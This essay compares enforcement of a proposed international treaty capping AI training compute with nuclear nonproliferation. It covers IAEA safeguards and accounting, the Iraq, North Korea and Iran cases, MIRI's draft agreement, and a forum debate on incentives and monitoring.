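# Would an AI Training Treaty Be Harder to Enforce Than the Nuclear Weapons Treaties?

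## What the two kinds of treaty forbid, and what enforcing them means

An AI training treaty would be an international agreement to ban or cap the training of AI systems above a stated amount of computation. No such treaty exists. Supporters fear that companies or governments will build an AI system too capable for anyone to control, and often cite the nuclear treaties as evidence that states can hold back a dangerous technology. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that favours a halt, cited past arms control agreements as models in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). The best known nuclear agreement is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970.

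In a short 2025 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, a contributor called DAL doubted that anything resembling the nuclear regime could work for AI, above all because that regime has only slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to stop everyone. DAL also argued that cheating would bring greater rewards and that inspectors would find computing harder to monitor. The first person to reply conceded that an AI treaty would, on balance, be harder to enforce, but argued that the world had never tried very hard at nonproliferation and that a treaty only has to gain time. They disagreed about whether the added difficulty would make an AI treaty unworkable, which depends on what each treaty forbids and what its enforcers have to do.

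### The nuclear bargain

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had the bomb by 1968: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others build them.

The non-nuclear states got two things in return. One was help with peaceful nuclear technology, which the nuclear powers have largely given. The other was Article VI, which commits members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but more than half a century later all five nuclear powers still have their weapons.

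A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal during negotiations. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that the notice period had already run. India, Israel and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined.

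The treaty forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons but allows them much of the technology. A non-nuclear state may run reactors and even enrich uranium, as long as it accepts inspection. This is workable because inspectors don't have to look for bombs if they can account for the fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium) that every nuclear weapon requires.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does that accounting. It uses bookkeeping, inspections and surveillance, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The NPT requires non-nuclear members to accept safeguards but leaves the details to agreements between each state and the agency. The IAEA cannot itself force a state to comply. If its Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the board can report the matter to the United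 Nations Security Council.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is made up of exporting countries that coordinate what nuclear material, equipment and know-how they will sell, and on what conditions, so that a buyer cannot easily turn a civilian purchase into a weapons programme. Both bodies leave it to governments, most often the United States, to punish violators through diplomatic pressure, sanctions and occasionally force.

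### Checks inside states and checks between rivals

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping its obligations, and in the nuclear field the word covers two rather different activities. Panda and McKeon (2026) distinguish them in *Trust, but P(verify)* and mildly complain that people who use nuclear history to discuss AI tend to slip from one to the other.

Nonproliferation verification takes place inside a state that has renounced nuclear weapons altogether. An international body, the IAEA, examines the state's civilian nuclear programme and tries to detect, early enough to matter, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material. This is the agency's working figure for what one weapon requires, set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

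In arms control, states verify each other's compliance. They are typically rivals that both have the weapons and intend to keep some of them. The parties agree on a protocol, and each judges for itself whether the other complies. Panda and McKeon stress that verification has no standard form. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of designated missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. The monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, relies entirely on remote sensors that detect signs of an explosion.

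An AI training treaty would need both kinds of enforcement. Each government would have to police companies and laboratories on its own territory, which resembles the IAEA's work. The United States and China would also have to convince each other that neither was running a secret state project, which is much closer to the problem of Cold War arms control. Enforcing the NPT never required both, because the treaty lets the five nuclear powers keep the weapons it forbids to everyone else.

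### What there is to regulate in AI

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these parameters. A computer runs the model on large amounts of data, measures the error in the results, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers first train a general model (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and it does not change the parameters. The amount of arithmetic in a training run is its compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Most of it happens on AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a stock of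 them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total processing speed. A data center is a building that holds the chips, their power supply and cooling, and the fast cables that let thousands of chips work on one run.

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the length of the run. By limiting the chips in one place, a regulator can therefore limit how large a run anyone could finish there in a given time. A treaty can set its rule in FLOP and check compliance by counting hardware, much as the NPT bans nuclear weapons while inspectors count plutonium and uranium.

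### A draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team has turned this idea into a draft agreement of fifteen articles, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say in advance how much training would produce such a system, so the draft bans activity well short of it. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

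The limits are compute thresholds. The times in the last column assume 16 H100 chips running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed. The one-week and two-year figures come from Scher and colleagues, and the post-training figure is calculated proportionally from theirs.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval | Up to about a week |
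| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

In the monitored band, a developer would have to show officials all the training code and data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The draft permits exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including some above the upper threshold.

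The ban would constrain developers immediately, because they had already passed 10^24 FLOP when the draft appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold in mid-2025. They set the threshold low to leave a margin for better training methods. Many existing models are free to download, and no treaty could recall them. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop people from turning such a model into a much stronger one.

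The draft relies mainly on hardware rules. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, if the chips are in the same place, share fast network links or work jointly on a task. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each party would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its clusters, register them by location, type and number, and move them into declared facilities open to inspection. Each party would then have to update its register at least every 90 days. Large data centers could stay where they are and in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

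New chips would be supervised from the factory until they were installed in a declared cluster. Sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial, the draft's equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips.

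Inspectors would continuously check that the chips inside the declared sites were not doing prohibited training. If they could not be confident enough of this, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Compute thresholds alone would not stop AI capabilities from advancing, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers work on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and the means of making them. A research division would classify each of these activities as banned or allowed under monitoring. Applied work in fields like drug discovery or climate modelling would remain unrestricted. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing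 auditors in some organisations. The NPT contains no comparable ban on research, though Scher and colleagues find a domestic precedent in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it.

An Executive Council would govern all this. It would at first have two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. A technical body under it would receive declarations and coordinate inspections, and both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence. Any party could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the council agreed and called for the inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Because the council decides by consensus, the treaty as drafted would allow either country to block a challenge inspection on its own soil.

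The response to a violation would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Other parties would agree not to treat these actions as aggression, and countries that had never signed could also be targets. To leave, a state would have to give 12 months' notice, four times what the NPT requires, and surrender or disable its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The text of the NPT has no similar requirement to give up equipment.

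Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls its numbers guesses that need further study and suggests that negotiators might leave them out of the treaty text.

### Four steps of enforcement

Enforcing a treaty means verifying compliance and responding to violations in a way that stops or deters them. For both nuclear material and AI chips, this takes four steps: knowing what exists, detecting a violation, detecting it in time, and responding effectively. A regime can do well at one step and fail at another.

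Inspectors first learn what exists from what governments declare. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the register of chip clusters would give an AI treaty a similar starting list. The difficulty is finding facilities that governments should have declared but did not. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s and missed its weapons programme because they were too deferential to look hard beyond what Iraq showed them.

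At a declared nuclear site, an inspector checks whether the material is still there. An inspector at a declared AI site could find every chip in place and still learn little about whether the treaty was being violated, since the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. The inspector needs some way to tell whether the computation is training or inference.

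How quickly a violation must be detected depends on breakout time, the period a violator needs to get from what is permitted to what is forbidden. By the arithmetic behind the table, if 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, a data center with 100,000 of them, equally well used, would need just under three hours. An inspection team with a day's notice would arrive long after the violation was complete. This example overstates the danger, because the legal limit is below what ordinary commercial models had already used by 2025, and a run big enough to produce superintelligence would presumably take far longer. Still, the short breakout time explains why Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring at declared sites instead of relying on visits.

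The last step, the response, can fail even when the others have worked. Acting on intelligence from member states, the IAEA demanded a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium production years before the country tested a weapon. North Korea still left the NPT, and it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

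## How nuclear safeguards detect diverted material

The IAEA has been checking nuclear material for more than sixty years, and people who ask whether anyone could monitor AI chips usually take its methods as the standard. According to the agency's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, inspectors in a state that has renounced nuclear weapons try to detect the removal of declared material from declared sites, secret production or processing at those sites, and any nuclear material or activity that the state never declared. The agency concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance, and it relies on the risk of early detection to deter cheating.

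The glossary defines diversion as the removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown". An inspector therefore only has to show that material is gone and nobody can account for it, not what the state did with it.

### How much material, and how soon

The significant quantity is the smallest loss of nuclear material that inspectors need to notice, and it allows for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with less.

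How quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on the conversion time, the time a state would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built the workshops, tested the process with dummy parts and finished the rest of the weapon. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA used these conversion time estimates to set three timeliness goals, the target times for detecting the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

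| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use material, such as plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
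| Indirect-use material, such as low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Spent fuel counts as direct-use because it contains plutonium, but its intense radioactivity makes the plutonium slower to extract. Low-enriched uranium, the fuel of most power reactors, needs more enrichment before it can go into a weapon.

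The one-month goal is looser than the conversion times would suggest. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. The IAEA accepts even longer intervals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity, and it now writes individual inspection plans for many states instead of applying one timetable to all. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), a Washington think tank, noted that in practice the agency gives more weight to the quantity goal than to timeliness, and that missing either goal is not evidence of diversion.

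### Declaring, counting and measuring

Safeguards begin with the records of each plant's operator, who measures the nuclear material and logs every movement. The government passes these accounts to the IAEA. It also supplies the design of each plant, starting with preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors check that the finished building matches the design, then choose where to take measurements. Full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so it does not cover mines and ore.

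For accounting purposes, a plant consists of one or more material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or remains. The operator takes a physical inventory of each area, usually once a year, and inspectors verify it. Their method depends on whether the material comes as separate items.

At most reactors and fuel stores, the uranium or plutonium sits inside fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal-clad rods that stay intact while they are on the site. Inspectors count the assemblies, check their identities, and test a random sample with radiation detectors to check that the contents match the records.

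Suppose a store holds 1,000 spent assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium in each, so two contain a significant quantity. If two are fakes, the chance that a random sample of n assemblies misses both is roughly (1 − n/1,000)². The 2001 glossary gives 90% as a "high" detection probability and 20% as a "low" one. Inspectors would have to test 684 assemblies to reach 90% and 106 to reach 20%. Item accounting is laborious, but inspectors can make it more accurate by testing more items, and they would find both fakes if they tested all 1,000 with a reliable test.

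Bulk material is harder. Enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas, fuel factories handle powder and pellets, and reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Inspectors cannot count a liquid, so they have to weigh it, sample it and analyse it. For each period they then draw up a balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

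With perfect measurements and complete records, the missing amount would be zero unless someone had taken material. In real plants it is almost never zero, because material sticks to pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate it, and every scale and chemical analysis has some error. The IAEA therefore compares the missing amount with its standard error, the typical size of the discrepancy that measurement error alone would produce.

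### A large plutonium plant

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the combined measurement uncertainty at a plant that size is 1%, the standard error on the year's balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. The 2001 glossary says that the IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 5% chance puts the alarm at 1.645 standard errors of 80 kg each, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to catch a loss 95% of the time, the loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors, for a total of about 3.3. The smallest loss that accounting alone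 would reliably detect is therefore 3.3 × 80 kg, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

With the IAEA's own "high" detection probability of 90%, the factor falls to 2.93 and the detectable loss to 234 kg, which is still 29 significant quantities. If someone took a single significant quantity (8 kg), the annual balance would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing. To detect a loss that small reliably, the plant would have to reduce its measurement uncertainty from 1% to about 0.03%.

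More frequent balances make sudden losses easier to detect. In one month the plant handles about 667 kg, so the standard error is 6.7 kg and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Slow diversion is harder to detect, because 8 kg spread over a year is less than 0.7 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly standard error. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the twelve balances together would reveal a loss of about 76 kg. If one instrument consistently read high or low, its errors would add up instead, and the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect over the year could remain as high as 264 kg.

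GAO's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing And The Problems Of Safeguarding* (1980), a report by the US Congress's auditors, warned that enough material for a weapon could be diverted and go undetected for a long time. In a 1990 paper, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked whether safeguards on bulk plants were effective at all. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* says he explained the technical and political obstacles in simple terms. By 1994, a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had a discrepancy of about 70 kg. The operator attributed it to material stuck in the equipment, and recovered most of it by dismantling and cleaning the equipment.

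The example is close to a worst case, because Japan is the only non-nuclear-weapon state to have built a reprocessing plant on this scale. Most reactors and fuel stores contain items that inspectors can count. But at large plants that handle material as liquid or powder, the IAEA cannot meet its own standard by accounting alone.

### Seals, cameras, swabs and satellites

The agency partly fills this gap with what it calls containment and surveillance. After inspectors measure a container's contents, they close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they usually don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record who moves what, and some send their data straight to the agency. In a reprocessing plant, thick concrete walls leave few practical routes for removing material, and inspectors can watch those routes with cameras and radiation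 detectors.

Cameras and seals would give inspectors a chance of noticing 8 kg of plutonium leaving by an unusual route, which the annual balance would almost certainly miss. But they do not measure the material, so they do not reduce the 80 kg standard error. The probability that a camera will catch a diversion is also much harder to estimate than the probability that a material balance will. The IAEA's 2001 glossary therefore describes accounting as the measure of "fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance as complementary. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors lose "continuity of knowledge" and have to measure everything again.

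Inspectors use environmental sampling to find traces of undeclared nuclear work. They wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory examines the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in weight) shows how far a plant has enriched its uranium. An operator who declares only low-enriched uranium but has made highly enriched uranium will find it difficult to remove every particle. The method requires inspectors to have physical access to the building.

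Analysts can use satellite images to monitor a site without anyone's permission. They can see new construction, power lines, excavation and traffic, and compare the site with what the state has declared. The images do not show what is inside a building or tunnel, so they can help inspectors decide where to request access but seldom establish what a state is doing there.

### Three secret programmes

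In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel and found it in its recorded location. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, elsewhere at the centre and at sites the agency knew nothing about. This programme was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council required Iraq to open any site to inspectors. A defector told American intelligence about the electromagnets, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed them being driven away on trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September the inspectors found documents on weapon design.

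A timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021) credits the IAEA with uncovering Iraq's programme. That is fair to the inspectors of 1991, but they had information from abroad and powers backed by a victorious coalition. Ordinary safeguards might not have protected even the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel. Routine inspections were months apart, so the agency could have learned of this too late if the war had not stopped the work.

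In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors swabbed equipment and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations, and the plutonium did not match the waste that should have come from the same batch.

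The analysis showed that the declaration was false, but it could not establish whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. American satellite photographs then revealed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown how much was missing. The IAEA asked to inspect the sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. In April the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council.

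The first public disclosure that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak came from outside the agency. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, made the announcement in Washington in August 2002. Western intelligence services may well have known already. Independent analysts used commercial satellite images to identify Natanz as an enrichment plant, and inspectors visited it in February 2003. Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in swabs from Natanz and from a Tehran workshop, which Iran had refurbished before letting them take samples. At least some of the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment from Pakistan.

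Iran's clear breaches were importing and processing uranium without telling the IAEA. Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation, because Iran's arrangements at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

### The Additional Protocol and the yearly verdict

Because of Iraq, governments concluded that inspectors had to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The IAEA started a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its board adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that states can choose to add to their ordinary safeguards agreements.

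A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must also report its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing even where no nuclear material is involved, its manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts, and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors gain "complementary access", which lets them visit places that hold no declared material and take swabs there. They generally have to give 24 hours' notice, but as little as two hours is enough for a building on a site they are already visiting. They still have no right to search a country at will, and the host can shield commercial secrets during a visit.

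On 30 June 2025 the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms voluntarily during two periods, the second of which ended in February 2021.

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state from inspection results, the state's declarations and other information. If the Additional Protocol is in force, the agency can reach the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but only if it finds no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. For 2024 it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. For another 61, it could conclude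 only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

That left 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 31 of them, the IAEA could draw a conclusion only about declared material. Three non-nuclear members of the NPT had no safeguards agreement in force, so the agency could draw no conclusion about them. More than half a century after the treaty took effect, the agency reaches its full conclusion for fewer than half of the treaty's members. Many of the others have little or no nuclear industry, and the lack of a full conclusion does not imply that the agency suspects a weapons programme.

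### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA currently cannot verify even the declared material in Iran. On 12 June 2025 its board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material at several undeclared places. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. According to Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), a Persian version of a report by the IAEA's director general, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July, agreed on new inspection procedures in September, and cancelled that agreement in November.

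The IAEA told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged sites. Their access has since shrunk. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In November 2026, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Bushehr, a reactor where inspectors can count fuel assemblies, has never been the main worry.

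The main worry is Iran's highly enriched uranium. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60% before the first strikes. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%, but the agency counts anything from 20% upwards as direct-use material. The stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, but inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock for seventeen months. In its November 2026 report, the agency says that it cannot conclude that no diversion has taken place, though it does not say that Iran has diverted anything.

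Inspectors also need to find a new enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, writes that the agency has never inspected the plant and does not know exactly where it is. Diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel complex. Satellite images show vehicles moving nearby, but they cannot show whether there is uranium inside.

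Satellites are more useful for the bombed buildings. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Rules Out Confirming Iran's Programme Is Peaceful Without Inspectors* (2026). The four Western powers on the board argue that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran's deputy foreign minister has said that inspectors will not see the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and Iran's other conditions are met.

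## The case that an AI training treaty would be harder to enforce

Even in Iran, inspectors know they are looking for a few hundred kilograms of a material that hardly anyone outside a government would want. Critics of an AI training treaty think its inspectors would lack this advantage, because they would be tracking a commercial product to prevent something that many of its buyers would like to do.

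People who write about controlling AI often compare it to controlling nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the comparison. In September 2026, The Economist judged that international limits on AI development might be harder to put into practice than control of nuclear weapons, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Economist оценил возможность ограничения развития ИИ*, 2026).

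### DAL's six differences

DAL, the forum contributor who doubted that the nuclear model could work, listed six differences between the two problems, three of which concern incentives.

| No. | DAL's claim | Type of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The NPT only slowed the spread of weapons, but an AI treaty would have to stop everyone | Standard of success |
| 1 | The great powers already had nuclear weapons, so the NPT cost them nothing important | Incentives |
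| 2 | Nuclear weapons have little economic value, but advanced AI would have a great deal | Incentives |
| 3 | Cheating pays more under a total ban than under a generous limit | Incentives |
| 4 | Everyone knows what counts as a nuclear weapon, but nobody knows how much AI training is dangerous | Drawing a line |
| 5 | AI training is much harder to monitor | Monitoring |

It is hard to draw a line between safe and dangerous AI training because a company that only wants a better product might train a dangerous system without realising it, whereas nobody has ever built a working atomic bomb by accident. A treaty can still set a limit, such as the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft, and inspectors can enforce it even if it is the wrong one. DAL warns that nobody knows the right limit, and that it will fall as chips and training methods improve.

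DAL predicts that governments could hide data centers more easily than nuclear sites, and that neither the United States nor China would let the other's inspectors near computers that hold its secrets.

### The argument from economic value

A nuclear weapon is useful only as a weapon, so states build one only deliberately, and only armed forces and perhaps terrorists have a reason to try. In the 1990s many people feared a black market in nuclear material from the former Soviet Union. DAL argues that the world still has no effective safeguard against such sales, and that the main reason they have not happened is that there is so little demand.

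Unlike nuclear weapons, advanced AI could make its owners extremely rich. Private companies with no interest in harming anyone are already trying to build it, and a treaty would have to restrain them as well as governments. DAL estimates that the people enforcing the nuclear regime have to worry about perhaps two dozen states. Under an AI regime, they would have to worry about anyone with a data center and a few hundred decent engineers. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives a rough measure of the private sector's lead, reporting that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

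A government that wanted to police all these companies would have to intrude heavily on civil liberties. If it was unwilling or too weak to do so, DAL argues that outsiders could hardly police the companies for it.

Company executives also make decisions that, for nuclear weapons, belong to heads of state. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of AI company heads to release a new model. The harm from a release would come later, through the people who used the model. No government has ever released a nuclear weapon for public use, so nuclear weapons offer no precedent for this.

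The economic argument is weaker than it looks in one respect, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models under a ban on large training runs. They would lose only the extra value of the more capable models they could no longer train. That could still be an enormous sum, and investors who had paid for data centers expecting to earn it would have good reason to fight the treaty.

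### Is AI more like drugs than weapons?

DAL suggests that AI is more like illegal drugs than nuclear weapons. Prison authorities can search everyone who comes in and watch inmates day and night, yet drugs still get in. When enough people want something, suppliers will find a new route if one is closed.

According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), advanced Nvidia chips have reportedly been smuggled into China on a large scale despite American export controls. But the Chinese government never agreed to those controls. If China joined a treaty, it would have to police the buyers itself. The smuggling is therefore better evidence about countries that stay outside a treaty, or only pretend to comply, than about countries that intend to comply.

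The comparison also depends on the size of the forbidden run. By the arithmetic behind MIRI's limits, 32 H100 chips could reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a year. At 2025 prices they would cost about $1 million, which a criminal group could easily afford. A run a hundred times larger would take a year on 3,200 chips, which would cost about $100 million. The buyer would also need a building, a large power supply and fast connections between the chips. A drug smuggler can sell a single kilogram, but a single chip would contribute almost nothing to a run of that size.

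Recruiting engineers would be another obstacle. DAL concedes that most people capable of building advanced AI would not want to work in a laboratory controlled by a drug cartel, though enough money might persuade some.

The drug comparison is therefore reasonable for training runs close to the ceiling but poor for much larger ones, at least while they need so many chips. The supplies for those larger runs are bulky and expensive and come from few places. Which case matters more depends on how large a run would have to be to produce superintelligence, which nobody knows.

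In another way the drug comparison is too optimistic. Police who seize half the cocaine bound for a city have done something useful, but one successful violation of an AI treaty could be enough to defeat its purpose. The system itself might be dangerous, and Klyman and Piliero argue that very little could be done to stop the model from spreading if its makers released it openly.

### Opposition at home

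According to DAL, nobody gets rich by building nuclear weapons, so a convincing treaty to abolish them would face few powerful opponents in the United States. This is an overstatement, since contractors do earn money from missiles, submarines and warheads, but they sell them to the government, which could end the business by cancelling its orders. AI companies have millions of customers besides the government. DAL compares their likely resistance to an AI treaty with American opposition to climate treaties, which has usually had more to do with economic interests than with foreign policy.

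Polling provides some evidence against the prediction of overwhelming domestic resistance. An AP-NORC poll from early October 2026, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. But the question was about speed, and people who are worried about their jobs or electricity bills may not want foreign inspectors in American data centers. A small industry with a great deal at stake can also prevail over a large majority whose preference is mild.

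That industry is divided. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is less than a ban, and employees do not set company policy.

Some investors think AI companies would gain from slowing down. The blog Continuations argues that businesses will need years to absorb what current models can do, while the cost of developing new ones keeps rising. On this view, AI companies are spending more for shrinking returns, but none can stop alone without losing its position. If this is right, they might welcome a treaty that bound them all. That shared interest would make the treaty easier to sign but not much easier to enforce, because a company that secretly broke it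 would gain an advantage over every competitor that complied.

Opponents could accept the treaty's aim but insist on more certainty than any inspection could provide. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the talks on a complete ban on nuclear testing in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations. The talks failed, partly over this difference, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left underground tests legal. Evidence from data centers would probably leave some uncertainty too, and a wealthy industry could pay people to point it out.

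### A technology with no equivalent of fissile material

AI Frontiers objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, usable in almost every part of the economy, while nuclear technology is much narrower. Nuclear technology supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and its most important political use is in weapons.

AI also lacks what economists call an excludable input, an essential resource that its owners can keep from everyone else. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others need and cannot get elsewhere. Fissile material meets this condition. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

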